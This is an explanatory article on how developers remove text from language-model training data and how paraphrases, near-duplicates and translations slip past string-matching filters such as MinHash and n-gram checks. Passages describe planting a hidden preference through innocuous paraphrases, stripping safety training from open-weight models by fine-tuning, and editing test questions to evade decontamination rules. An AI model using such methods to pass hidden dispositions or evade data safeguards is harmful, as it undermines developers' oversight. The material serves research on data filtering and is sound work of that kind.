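# Paraphrases and Near-Duplicates of Removed Training Data: How Much of the Signal Survives

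## What it means to remove a training signal

Developers of language models routinely try to remove some of the text from their training data. They do this to stop a model from reciting private or copyrighted passages, to keep test questions out of training so that test scores stay meaningful, or to keep the model ignorant of dangerous subjects. Most removal methods search for matching strings, which can miss edited copies, paraphrases and translations of the same content that often appear elsewhere in the data. How much of the removed signal these variants restore depends heavily on what the developer was trying to remove, which the word "removal" doesn't specify.

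### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, describes training as a loop. The model reads a passage and outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training program computes a loss of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. For example, if the model reads the first ten words of "The reactor was shut down on Tuesday after a coolant leak" and gives "leak" a probability of 0.05, the loss at that position is about 3.0. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. Gradient descent then adjusts each of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, slightly to lower the average loss, and the loop repeats with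 more text. Developers call the long first run pretraining. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set.

This training loop does not distinguish between kinds of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give example sentences whose last word a model might learn to predict. From one, the model can learn that the square root of 4 is 2, and from another, that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. From a third, it can learn to associate professors with male pronouns if similar sentences recur often enough. The training signal in a piece of data is whatever the model learns from it, whether intended or not.

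All these signals end up unlabeled in the same weights. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that this makes deleting data from a model quite unlike deleting it from a database, where one can find the row and remove it. A developer can either edit the training text and train a new model, or adjust the trained weights to try to get a similar result.

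### Where developers remove data, and why

Deduplication removes repeated text from a training set. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Over 1% of the tokens that models generated without a prompt were in passages copied verbatim from the training data. Deduplication cut that rate about tenfold, which reduces the leakage of private or copyrighted text. It also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, so they take less compute to train on.

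Decontamination removes test questions and their copies from training data. The tests are mostly benchmarks, public sets of questions that developers use to compare models. A model that has trained on the questions can score well from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems.

A third group of developers filters out hazardous knowledge, such as virology that could help someone build a weapon. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) focuses on open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Users can strip most safety training from such a model within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers hope that knowledge the model never acquired will be much harder to bring out than knowledge it has only been trained not to reveal. Developers of biology models also use this safeguard. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability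 of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans.

Unlearning is an attempt to make an existing model behave as if it had never seen certain data, called the forget set. Bogen and colleagues trace the interest in it to the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Retraining a large model for every request would be too expensive, so researchers looked for shortcuts. People have since proposed unlearning for copyright and safety too. Pandey (2026) notes in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* that systems increasingly have to forget entire domains, such as toxic language, as well as individual data points.

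### Kinds of duplicate

In all of these settings, someone has to decide which texts count as "the same", and the reactor sentence shows that these decisions can differ widely.

| Text in the training set | Relation to the original | What it shares with the original |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor was shut down on Tuesday after a coolant leak | Exact duplicate | Every word |
| The reactor was closed down on Tuesday after a coolant leak | Fuzzy duplicate | Ten of eleven words, in order |
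| Leaking coolant forced operators to halt the reactor on Tuesday | Semantic duplicate (paraphrase) | The event, but no run of more than two words |
| Der Reaktor wurde am Dienstag nach einem Kühlmittelleck abgeschaltet | Semantic duplicate (translation) | The event, but no words |

An exact duplicate is identical to the original apart from formatting. A fuzzy duplicate shares most of the original's tokens, with some replaced, inserted or reordered. The term comes from *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026). A semantic duplicate has the same content as the original in different words.

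Fuzzy duplicates are defined by their shared tokens, so they can differ in meaning. Changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in a sentence produces a fuzzy duplicate that reports a different event. Such pairs are common in web text. Lee and colleagues found two flight advertisements in C4 that were built on one template, the first for Halifax to Basel and the second for Maui to Dubrovnik. A deduplication tool should probably drop one of them, although neither contains the other's facts.

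For test questions, "the same content" needs a more careful definition. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training text as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the test question. They call training on such texts soft contamination. One of their examples is a Python exercise to write a function that flattens a nested list. The benchmark's solution uses a loop and a stack, while a file in the training data uses a function that calls itself. The two programs look little alike, but anyone who has learned the second can do the exercise. A training problem that is more general than the test question also counts, even if learning to solve the test question isn't enough to solve the training problem.

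Representational near-duplicates differ from all of these in that they exist only relative to a particular model. A model turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can treat as a vector. Two texts are representational near-duplicates if their vectors nearly coincide, whatever their wording. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

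which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A multilingual model might well place the German reactor sentence next to the English one, where a model trained only on English would not.

Closeness in this space is only a rough guide to whether two texts have the same content. Spiesberger and colleagues took the training texts closest to each programming question and used another language model to judge which were true duplicates. Among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, it judged only about 60–85% to be duplicates. Texts that are close to a test question without duplicating it can also teach a model very little about the answer. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on the closest such texts for another benchmark, its score barely changed.

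None of these definitions is the only correct one. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. The paper hypothesizes that some memorization remains because there are several equally valid definitions of a duplicate, and no tool covers them all at scale.

### Kinds of signal

The relevant definition depends on the kind of signal. Four kinds are common: a wording, a fact, a way to solve a task, and a disposition.

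If the model has learned the wording of the reactor sentence, it will continue "The reactor was shut down on" with exactly the original words. If it has learned the fact, it can answer a question about why the reactor stopped, in any phrasing or language. The difference matters legally. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) explains that copyright generally protects the expression of facts but not the facts themselves, so a publisher's complaint is mainly about wording. Someone who wants a home address removed from a model wants the fact itself gone, however it is worded.

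A way to solve a task is more abstract. If an examiner asks what operators should do when a reactor loses coolant, the reactor sentence supplies part of the answer, but so would a report on a different reactor that shares no specific fact with it. A disposition is a standing tendency in the model's behaviour, such as a preference or a bias, and it may have no visible connection to the subject of the training text.

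Whether a paraphrase carries the signal of a removed text depends on whether that signal is the text's wording or a fact it states. A paraphrase probably carries little of the wording signal, because it changes the words, and Shilov and colleagues found that memorization depends much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. It probably does carry the signal for a fact, since a faithful paraphrase still states the fact, but this doesn't establish how readily a model learns the fact from the paraphrase.

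Asking how much of a signal survives paraphrasing misses dispositions that the paraphrasing itself can add. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love dolphins and then had it paraphrase sentences that had nothing to do with animals. They discarded paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning or contained telltale words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the remaining paraphrases, named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy fine-tuned on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried, so it is not a general rule. Where it does occur, a filter that compares the content of paraphrases and originals would not detect the added signal.

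### The counterfactual standard

A training signal has been successfully removed if the model behaves like one trained without it. This test is counterfactual because it compares the model with another that might have existed.

The idea has a precise form for single texts. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets $S$ of the data and asks how much better the models that had a text $x$ perform on it than the models that did not:

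$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure and $M$ measures performance on $x$, for instance how accurately a model predicts its tokens. The score correctly measures the effect of one listed text. But if the data also contain fifty lightly edited copies of the reactor sentence, the models trained without the exact sentence are still trained on most of the copies. Both groups may then complete the sentence about equally well, which would put the score near zero. A developer who concluded from this score that the model had not memorized the sentence would be wrong.

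The same gap appears when a developer removes data. Let $D$ be the training data, $L$ the texts on the developer's list, and $C$ every text that carries the signal. Retraining without the list produces the model $A(D \setminus L)$. The counterfactual standard requires $A(D \setminus C)$, which is stricter whenever the list misses some of those texts. Researchers usually use the weaker comparison, treating retraining from scratch on the remaining data as the "gold standard" of unlearning. Certified unlearning, as *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) describes it, requires a procedure that takes less computation and produces a model provably close to the retrained one. A method could meet this requirement and still leave the reactor story fully intact, because a paraphrase of it was in the remaining data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly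 Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models retrained without listed passages still completed up to 40% of them word for word.

One objection to the stricter standard is that nobody can write down $C$. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. Removing every copyrighted picture of him that you can identify still leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue, and the human form may get rid of him, but it also removes a great deal that nobody meant to lose. The boundary of $C$ is a judgement call for a concept like this, but much less so for the reactor sentence, at least when the signal is the wording or the bare fact. The standard seems most useful as a target that becomes less precise as the signal gets more abstract.

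The standard also allows the model to still produce the output, as long as it does no better than a model trained without the signal. A model that never saw any report of the incident could still guess "leak" after "coolant". Similarly, Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may produce a particular phone number after all data containing it has been removed, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

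Some researchers have tried to build the gap between the list and the signal into the definition. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, treat the unwanted material as a probability distribution $p_1$, the material worth keeping as $p_2$, and the edited data as $p$. They then require

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\Vert\, p) \ge \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_2 \,\Vert\, p) \le \varepsilon.$$

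The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ is the extra loss from predicting samples from $q$ with $p$ instead of $q$ itself. The distribution of the edited data must therefore predict the unwanted domain poorly and the rest well. Experiments with the framework suggest that a domain can be hard to remove. On a collection of online comments, random deletion had to remove all of the unwanted comments before a classifier's recall on them, the share it correctly identifies, fell by half. Deleting the most distinctive comments first still required deleting 85%. The framework needs samples that represent the unwanted domain, so it makes finding $C$ easier but doesn't fully solve that problem.

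Experimenters can avoid this problem more neatly by planting the signal themselves. Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters on the same English text, but inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the data of one model in each pair, each between 1 and 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the planned insertions. Many of the biographies were fictitious, made by filling a template with random details, so the web is unlikely to contain paraphrases of them. The model trained without the insertions is therefore close to a true $A(D \setminus C)$. Developers can't do this for text that came with the web crawl, so they have to find the carriers first.

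## How string matching works and what passes through it

Developers usually start searching for these texts by comparing strings, because a program can do this across billions of documents with little computation. Lee and colleagues indexed the 350 gigabytes of C4 for repeated passages in under 12 hours on one large machine, a negligible amount of computation compared with training a model on that data. Developers usually combine several string methods, which differ in how much two texts must share to count as a match.

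### Identical documents

Document hashing is the simplest method. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, so that identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never share one. A program computes this number for each document and deletes any document whose number it has already seen, without comparing any two documents directly.

Hashing alone can remove much of a web crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, describes hashing as the first of three passes over the data. That pass eliminated 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion.

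Changing a single character in a document gives it an unrelated hash. Lee and colleagues found two copies of a news story in the same dataset that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". A program that removes duplicates by hashing whole documents would keep both.

### Repeated passages

A program can use a suffix array to find passages that occur more than once, wherever they start. It joins the whole dataset into one long string, lists the string's suffixes, and sorts them alphabetically. A suffix is everything from some position to the end. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the word "banana", whose sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The string "ana" occurs twice in "banana", and the two suffixes that begin with it are neighbours in the sorted list. The same happens in a dataset of any size, so the program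 can find every repeated passage by reading down the list once and comparing each entry with the next.

Lee and colleagues removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens. Matches of under 10 tokens were too common to be informative, because ordinary phrases recur often. The team found no false positives when it inspected 25-token matches by hand, and it doubled that length to be safe.

This margin protects innocent text, but it also prevents the method from removing short texts. In one of their datasets, a set of single news sentences, 90% of the entries had fewer than 50 tokens, so the method could not have removed them even if they matched word for word. It would also miss two exact copies of the reactor sentence, unless the text around them matched too. It misses a longer passage if edits leave no run of 50 tokens unchanged.

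### Shared runs of words

Test questions are often short, so decontamination needs shorter matches. Most developers look for shared n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens. For GPT-3, OpenAI dropped training text that shared any 13-gram with a test example. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI later checked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and that Meta checked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3.

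Suppose the reactor sentence is a test item. It has only 11 words, so a 13-word rule can't catch even an exact copy, though an 8-word rule would. If "closed" replaces "shut", the longest remaining run is "down on Tuesday after a coolant leak", which has seven words and 36 characters. An 8-word rule and a 50-character rule would both miss this version. (An 8-token rule might still catch it, because some tokenizers split "coolant" in two.) The paraphrase shares at most two words in a row with the original, which is too few for any usable rule to match.

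Lowering n catches more edited copies but also flags more ordinary phrases. One remedy is to ignore very common phrases. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that matches runs of 8 to 13 but skips any that occur more than 10,000 times in the data. Liu and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to find a single value of n that works.

A developer also has to decide how many n-grams must match. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a paper on synthetic textbooks, flags a document if it shares one 13-gram with a test item. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a looser rule that removes a pretraining document if it contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-grams in a test item. The percentage refers to the item's n-grams rather than the document's, so the rule can still find a short question inside a very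 long page.

A few edits can get a question past either rule. A 60-token question has 48 overlapping 13-grams. Replacing the 15th, 30th and 45th tokens leaves nine of those 13-grams intact, or 19%, which is below Reflection's threshold. Replacing every 13th token changes four tokens and leaves no 13-gram intact, so the stricter rule also misses the question.

### Similar documents

MinHash finds documents that share most of their n-grams, even if the shared parts are scattered. It approximates the Jaccard similarity of two documents. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of n-grams in the documents, then

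$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either. The reactor sentence has nine three-word n-grams. Replacing "shut" with "closed" changes three of them, so the two versions share six n-grams out of twelve and $J = 0.5$. The paraphrase shares none, so $J = 0$, and the same is true of the German translation.

A billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash therefore replaces each document with a short signature. It applies a hash function to every n-gram in the document, keeps only the smallest result, and repeats this with many other hash functions.

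Each n-gram that occurs in either document is equally likely to get the smallest hash, and the two documents have the same minimum exactly when the n-gram with the smallest hash occurs in both. This happens with probability $J$. The share of hash functions on which two signatures agree is therefore an estimate of $J$, as *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains.

Comparing all the signatures would still take too long. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ hashes and comparing only documents that agree on every hash in at least one band. Two documents agree on a given band with probability $J^r$, so they fail to agree on any band with probability $(1-J^r)^b$. The chance that the program catches the pair is

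$$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b.$$

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose 14 bands of 8 hashes for their widely used collection of web text. They were aiming at documents that are at least 75% similar. Lee and colleagues had used 450 bands of 20, which requires 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112. The formula gives these chances:

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
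|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

More hashes make the cutoff sharper, but Penedo and colleagues used fewer, accepting more uncertainty near the threshold to save compute and storage.

*From Zero to Hero* (2026) compares two deduplication programs on Armenian web text, both with 14 bands of 8. The groups of duplicates that both programs found had a median similarity of 0.79, while the groups that only one found had a median of 0.62. Whether a filter catches a moderately edited copy therefore depends partly on chance.

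With three-word n-grams, the edited reactor sentence has about a 5% chance of being caught. With the five-word n-grams that FineWeb uses, the two versions share only three out of eleven, and the chance falls below 0.1%. The paraphrase has $J = 0$, so $P = 0$ at every setting.

After a small edit, a long document scores much higher than a short sentence does. Replacing one word in the middle of a 500-word article changes only five of its 496 five-word n-grams. The similarity is then 0.98, so MinHash will almost certainly catch the pair.

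But the edits have to be sparse as well as small. If someone replaces every tenth word of that article, about half of the n-grams change, the similarity falls to about 0.34, and the chance of detection is about 0.2%. A search for repeated 50-token passages would also miss the copy, since no more than nine words in a row survive. A rule that flags any shared run of eight words would find it, but developers generally run such rules only against a list of test questions.

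Many pipelines check the candidate pairs more carefully before they delete anything. Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8, where

$$\text{EditSim}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDistance}(x,y)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

and the edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Counting in words, the edited reactor sentence scores 0.91 and would easily pass. But the check only applies to pairs that MinHash has already proposed, so it prevents wrong deletions without finding any more duplicates.

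### Removing documents or passages

MinHash compares whole documents and suffix arrays compare sequences, so they miss different things. MinHash deletes an entire document if it matches another, while suffix arrays usually remove only the repeated passage.

Suppose that a 3,000-word page reproduces a 300-word article in full. The two share only about a tenth of their combined n-grams, so MinHash has almost no chance of matching them, while a suffix array finds the copied text easily. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports that after MinHash deduplication, 180 of 2,944 sampled documents had at least half their content in the training set. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in a web crawl and that only exact substring matching could identify. According to *Git History Is a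 Pangenome* (2026), a substring pass on the RefinedWeb dataset removed 18% of what MinHash had left.

MinHash can also catch near-duplicates that a suffix array misses. A page built from a template may have a new name or date every few words, which leaves no long repeated passage for a suffix array to find. MinHash can still match the page to others from the same template if the altered words are a small enough share of the text.

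Cutting out a passage leaves the rest of the document in the data. If a web page gives a test question followed by a worked solution, removing only the question leaves the solution. The filter in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also removes up to 200 characters on each side of a match, and discards any document it has to split more than ten times. Lee and colleagues also warn that a filter might remove attribution text, which often recurs across documents, and leave the content it belongs to.

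### Copies that deduplication keeps

Deduplication is designed to reduce repetition, not to remove a text altogether. FineWeb's program links similar documents into clusters and keeps one document from each, chosen at random. Removing a passage completely would mean removing the last copy too.

In practice, more than one copy often remains. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 snapshots of their web crawl against each other, which removed up to 90% of the oldest ones. Models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data without deduplication. In one old snapshot, the surviving text was worse than the removed text and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which worked much better but means that a page appearing in every snapshot can survive 96 times. They suspect that most of the benefit comes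 from breaking up enormous clusters of duplicates, and that removing duplicates from clusters of fewer than about 100 documents can do harm.

Computing limits have a similar effect. *Olmo 3* split the documents into 32 parts and ran MinHash on each part separately. If the split was random, two near-identical documents had only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part. The pass still removed 24% of the documents, presumably because many clusters of near-duplicates were large. These choices are sensible for training a good model with limited compute, but they work poorly for removing a particular text.

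### What deduplication achieved and missed

In 2021, Lee and colleagues reported a tenfold drop in unprompted copying after comparing three models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. Near-duplicates identified with MinHash made up 3% of the documents, and repeated passages made up 7% of the tokens. Both kinds of deduplication produced the drop, but removing passages reduced copying slightly more.

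This is a large improvement, but the test measures what a model produces without a prompt. Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of training documents. When a document had duplicates in the original data, the model trained on the original data produced a close match to the real continuation over 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but they still copied these documents more than documents that had always been unique. Lee and colleagues suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

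*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested the same three models in 2022, counting a passage as memorized if the model reproduced its next 50 tokens exactly. For passages occurring fewer than 35 times in the original C4, removing repeated substrings cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. Deduplication still helped for passages with up to about 100 repeats but made no difference above that. The models were significantly more likely to reproduce passages with at least 408 repeats than passages with fewer.

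Deduplication failed for the passages with the most copies to remove, which seems odd. The authors attribute this to the duplicates that every tool misses at this scale. A passage with hundreds of exact copies probably has many altered copies too, and Shilov and colleagues later found many altered copies in a dataset that had already been deduplicated at the document level. But some of these passages may just be easy to predict. In a related experiment on C4, the authors found that many of the passages with around 150 repeats were mostly blank space. A model could complete those correctly without having memorized them, so the result probably overstates how much deduplication missed.

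### String methods in recent reports

Developers still use all of these methods. *Olmo 3* describes hashing, MinHash and then a suffix-array pass for boilerplate. The Index developers ran MinHash over tens of billions of documents, then removed repeated substrings. Reflection's pipeline for pretraining data uses hashing, MinHash and edit distance, followed by the 13-gram rule for test questions. *From Zero to Hero* and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which covers multilingual data, use the same 14 bands of 8 as FineWeb.

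*Beyond Rephrasing* notes that its 13-gram check does not rule out paraphrased leakage. For the tasks it used after pretraining, Reflection compared runs of seven characters instead of whole words, and lowered the required Jaccard similarity from 0.95 to 0.80 when one of the texts came from a test. Changing a word reduces similarity less with character runs, because most of the runs in neighbouring words stay intact. Even so, the edited reactor sentence scores only 0.65 on this measure and the paraphrase 0.14, so both would pass. *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can all have low similarity, and calls the method "a practical but imperfect control".

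A few developers also check for similar meaning. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) found that MinHash caught near-duplicates among the factual claims in their training data but missed paraphrases, so they also compared embeddings.

For translated data, it helps to filter the source text before translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a very large collection of web text machine-translated into dozens of languages. For a controlled experiment, its developers filtered the English source to remove documents that overlapped with English test questions, but they did not decontaminate the released collection. Anyone who trains on it and checks only for English n-grams should expect to find almost no matches, even where the source contained a test question word for word.

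## Why different wordings can produce the same update

Training on a translation that shares no words with a removed text can still change a model's weights much as the removed text would have. String filters miss this similarity because they compare wording, while training depends on each text's gradient. A text's gradient measures how fast the loss on that text changes as each of the model's weights changes. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one also lowers the loss on the other, however different their wording.

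### The first-order rule

Suppose a developer has removed a text $x$ but left a variant $x'$ in the data. Let $\ell(w,x)$ be the loss on $x$ of a model with weights $w$, and let $g(x)$ be its gradient. A step of gradient descent on $x'$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights from $w$ to $w - \eta\, g(x')$. Over a small enough step the loss on $x$ changes almost linearly, so

$$\ell(w - \eta\, g(x'),\, x) - \ell(w, x) \approx -\eta\, \langle g(x), g(x') \rangle.$$

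The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step on the variant lowers the loss on the removed text if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative.

A step on an exact copy would change the loss by $-\eta \lVert g(x) \rVert^2$. Dividing the variant's effect by the copy's gives

$$\frac{\langle g(x), g(x') \rangle}{\lVert g(x) \rVert^2} = c \, \frac{\lVert g(x') \rVert}{\lVert g(x) \rVert},$$

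where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. When the gradients have equal length, a paraphrase at cosine $c$ does $c$ times the work of a copy.

Suppose a web crawl contains the reactor sentence once, along with nine paraphrases whose gradients each have a cosine of 0.3 with the sentence's gradient. A filter deletes the sentence but misses the paraphrases. Together, the paraphrases still lower the loss on the deleted sentence by $9 \times 0.3 = 2.7$ times as much as the sentence itself would have. Before the deletion, the total reduction was 3.7 times as much, so the filter removed only 27% of it.

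Some of that 2.7 has nothing to do with the reactor. Training on any two English texts teaches a model some of the same grammar and common words, so their gradients are usually somewhat similar. If random pairs have a cosine of 0.1, each paraphrase contributes 0.2 more than an unrelated text would, and the deleted sentence would have contributed 0.9 more. The nine paraphrases then supply $1.8 / 0.9 = 2$ times the deleted sentence's specific effect. This lower figure is closer to what the counterfactual standard requires, because a model trained without the signal would still have trained on other English text.

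### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that steps are small and that gradients stay fixed while the model trains. The first assumption holds fairly well. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) used the same rule to estimate how much each training text contributes to a model. On GPT-2, a small language model, the rule's error for a single step was generally below 10%, and adding the next term of the approximation brought it below 4%. However, the paper derived the rule for plain gradient descent. Developers mostly use optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the update to each weight, so the inner product is only a proxy in those cases.

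Gradients change over a training run. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, assume only that the *relative* influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable. They checked this assumption on a small image classifier and on language models.

The absolute size of the influence does change, because the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the correct token (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*). This factor is 0.95 when the model gives "leak" a probability of 0.05, but only 0.1 when that probability reaches 0.9. The first few paraphrases therefore have most of the effect, and nine of them will not have nine times the effect of one.

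Deleting a single text is even less effective when paraphrases of it remain in the training set. If the model has already learned most of the text's content from the paraphrases, the text itself would have added little. Without the text, the model also has a higher loss when it reaches each paraphrase, so it probably learns more from it. The second-order formula of Wang and colleagues captures part of this effect, since it splits the contribution of a text among its similar copies when the training set contains many of them.

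### Why the gradients overlap

A language model consists largely of linear layers, which multiply an incoming vector $a$ by a matrix of weights. During training, the program also computes an error signal $e$ for each layer, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Wang and colleagues show that for two single inputs, the inner product of the layer's gradients splits into two factors:

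$$\langle g, g' \rangle = (a \cdot a')\,(e \cdot e').$$

To compare two whole texts, we sum this product over every pair of positions, one from each text. The texts therefore push a layer's weights in the same direction to the extent that the layer both receives a similar input and needs a similar correction at some position in each.

The version of the reactor sentence with "closed" instead of "shut" meets both conditions at almost every position. The looser paraphrase, "Leaking coolant forced operators to halt the reactor on Tuesday", meets them in fewer places. Like the original, it trains the model to predict "Tuesday" after a mention of a reactor and the word "on". But it doesn't train the model to predict a leak after "coolant", because "leaking" comes before "coolant".

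The order of phrases in a training sequence strongly affects its influence on a model's completions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated this influence for synthetic sequences. It was consistently high when the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the completion, and consistently lower when the order was reversed. With pairs of English and Mandarin text, in a model with 52 billion parameters, reversing the order cut the influence by at least a factor of ten. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning but reverses the order can therefore have little influence on the same completion.

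### Alignment grows with scale

The gradients of a text and its translation are more similar in some models than in others. To measure this, researchers in March 2026 translated 1,000 documents and also made surface changes to them. They computed the gradient of every version in models of several sizes and at several stages of training, then took the cosine between each document's gradient and those of its variants. They compared these cosines with those of randomly paired documents to account for the similarity that all texts share.

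Documents with the same meaning had more closely aligned gradients in larger and more capable models. In small models, gradient similarity depended mainly on shared tokens. Semantic structure also became more prominent during training. The same filter applied to the same data could therefore leave more of a signal for a larger model.

That is worrying for anyone who tests a filter on a small model first. But the measurement compares gradients of whole documents, so it doesn't show which signal the variants restore. The gradients could align because the documents share a fact, or only because they share a subject. Alignment also doesn't necessarily mean that the model can recite the original, since memorization depends more on tokens than on meaning.

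To explain the pattern, the researchers split each gradient into three parts:

$$g(x) = g_{\text{global}} + g_{\text{semantic}} + g_{\text{surface}}.$$

All texts share the global part of the gradient. Texts with the same meaning also share the semantic part, and the surface part depends on the wording. The semantic share, $s$, is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from meaning after the global part is removed, so if $s$ were 1, every paraphrase would be as good as a copy. In the reactor example, where the cosines are 0.3 for paraphrases and 0.1 for random pairs, $s = (0.3 - 0.1)/(1 - 0.1) \approx 0.22$.

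### Effective sample size

The semantic share also determines how much independent information a dataset contains. Suppose a training set has $n$ documents drawn at random from $K$ equally common meanings. Any two documents have the same meaning with probability $1/K$. If they do, the specific parts of their gradients have a correlation of $s$, and otherwise the correlation is zero. Averaging all $n$ gradients then reduces noise only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent ones would:

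$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + s\,\dfrac{n-1}{K}}.$$

A million documents with 100,000 distinct meanings among them count as a million independent documents at $s = 0$, about 250,000 at $s = 0.3$, and about 91,000 at $s = 1$. Adding more documents with the same meanings can never raise the effective number above $K/s$. If some meanings are more common than others, the chance that two random documents share a meaning replaces $1/K$.

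The formula has a serious limitation for removal because it describes an average over the whole dataset. A web crawl may contain thousands of paraphrases of a famous news story and none of a private letter, but the formula gives the same $n_{\text{eff}}$ whichever one the developer wants to remove.

The researchers then trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of limited size. Small models lost little from the repetition, while the penalty rose quickly for larger ones. If $\Delta$ is the relative increase in loss and $C$ is the training compute, the results fitted

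$$\Delta \approx a\, C^{\beta} K^{-\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ close to 1, so halving the pool roughly doubled the penalty. Losses predicted from this formula were off by about 0.8% on average.

These runs used *exact* repeats as a stand-in for semantic duplicates, because the researchers couldn't afford to train the multi-billion-parameter models in which paraphrases should begin to act like copies. The runs therefore show how much redundancy harms a model, but not that paraphrases produce redundancy. The researchers took the penalty's steep rise with compute as support for a growing semantic share, which seems too generous. Two exact copies have identical gradients at any given set of weights, whatever the model's size, so the extra penalty for larger models probably has another cause. Larger models may be better at memorizing repeated text. The evidence that semantic duplicates become better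 substitutes with scale comes from the gradient measurements.

### Embeddings, hidden states and gradients

Comparing gradients directly requires a lot of memory, since a single gradient of a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes up about 4.7 gigabytes (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026, *Select or Project?*). Developers who look for near-duplicates by meaning therefore use smaller vectors, and what counts as a representational near-duplicate depends on which vectors they choose.

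The option that usually takes the least compute is an external embedding, from a separate model built for search and comparison. It doesn't depend on which model the developer is training, so it can't reflect the difference between a small model that treats a translation as unrelated text and a large one that doesn't.

A trained model's hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes a text, can be close for two texts that have no words in common. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compared the hidden states of English sentences with those of their paraphrases and translations. The paraphrases and translations showed a similar pattern, and the paraphrases were, if anything, slightly less similar to the originals.

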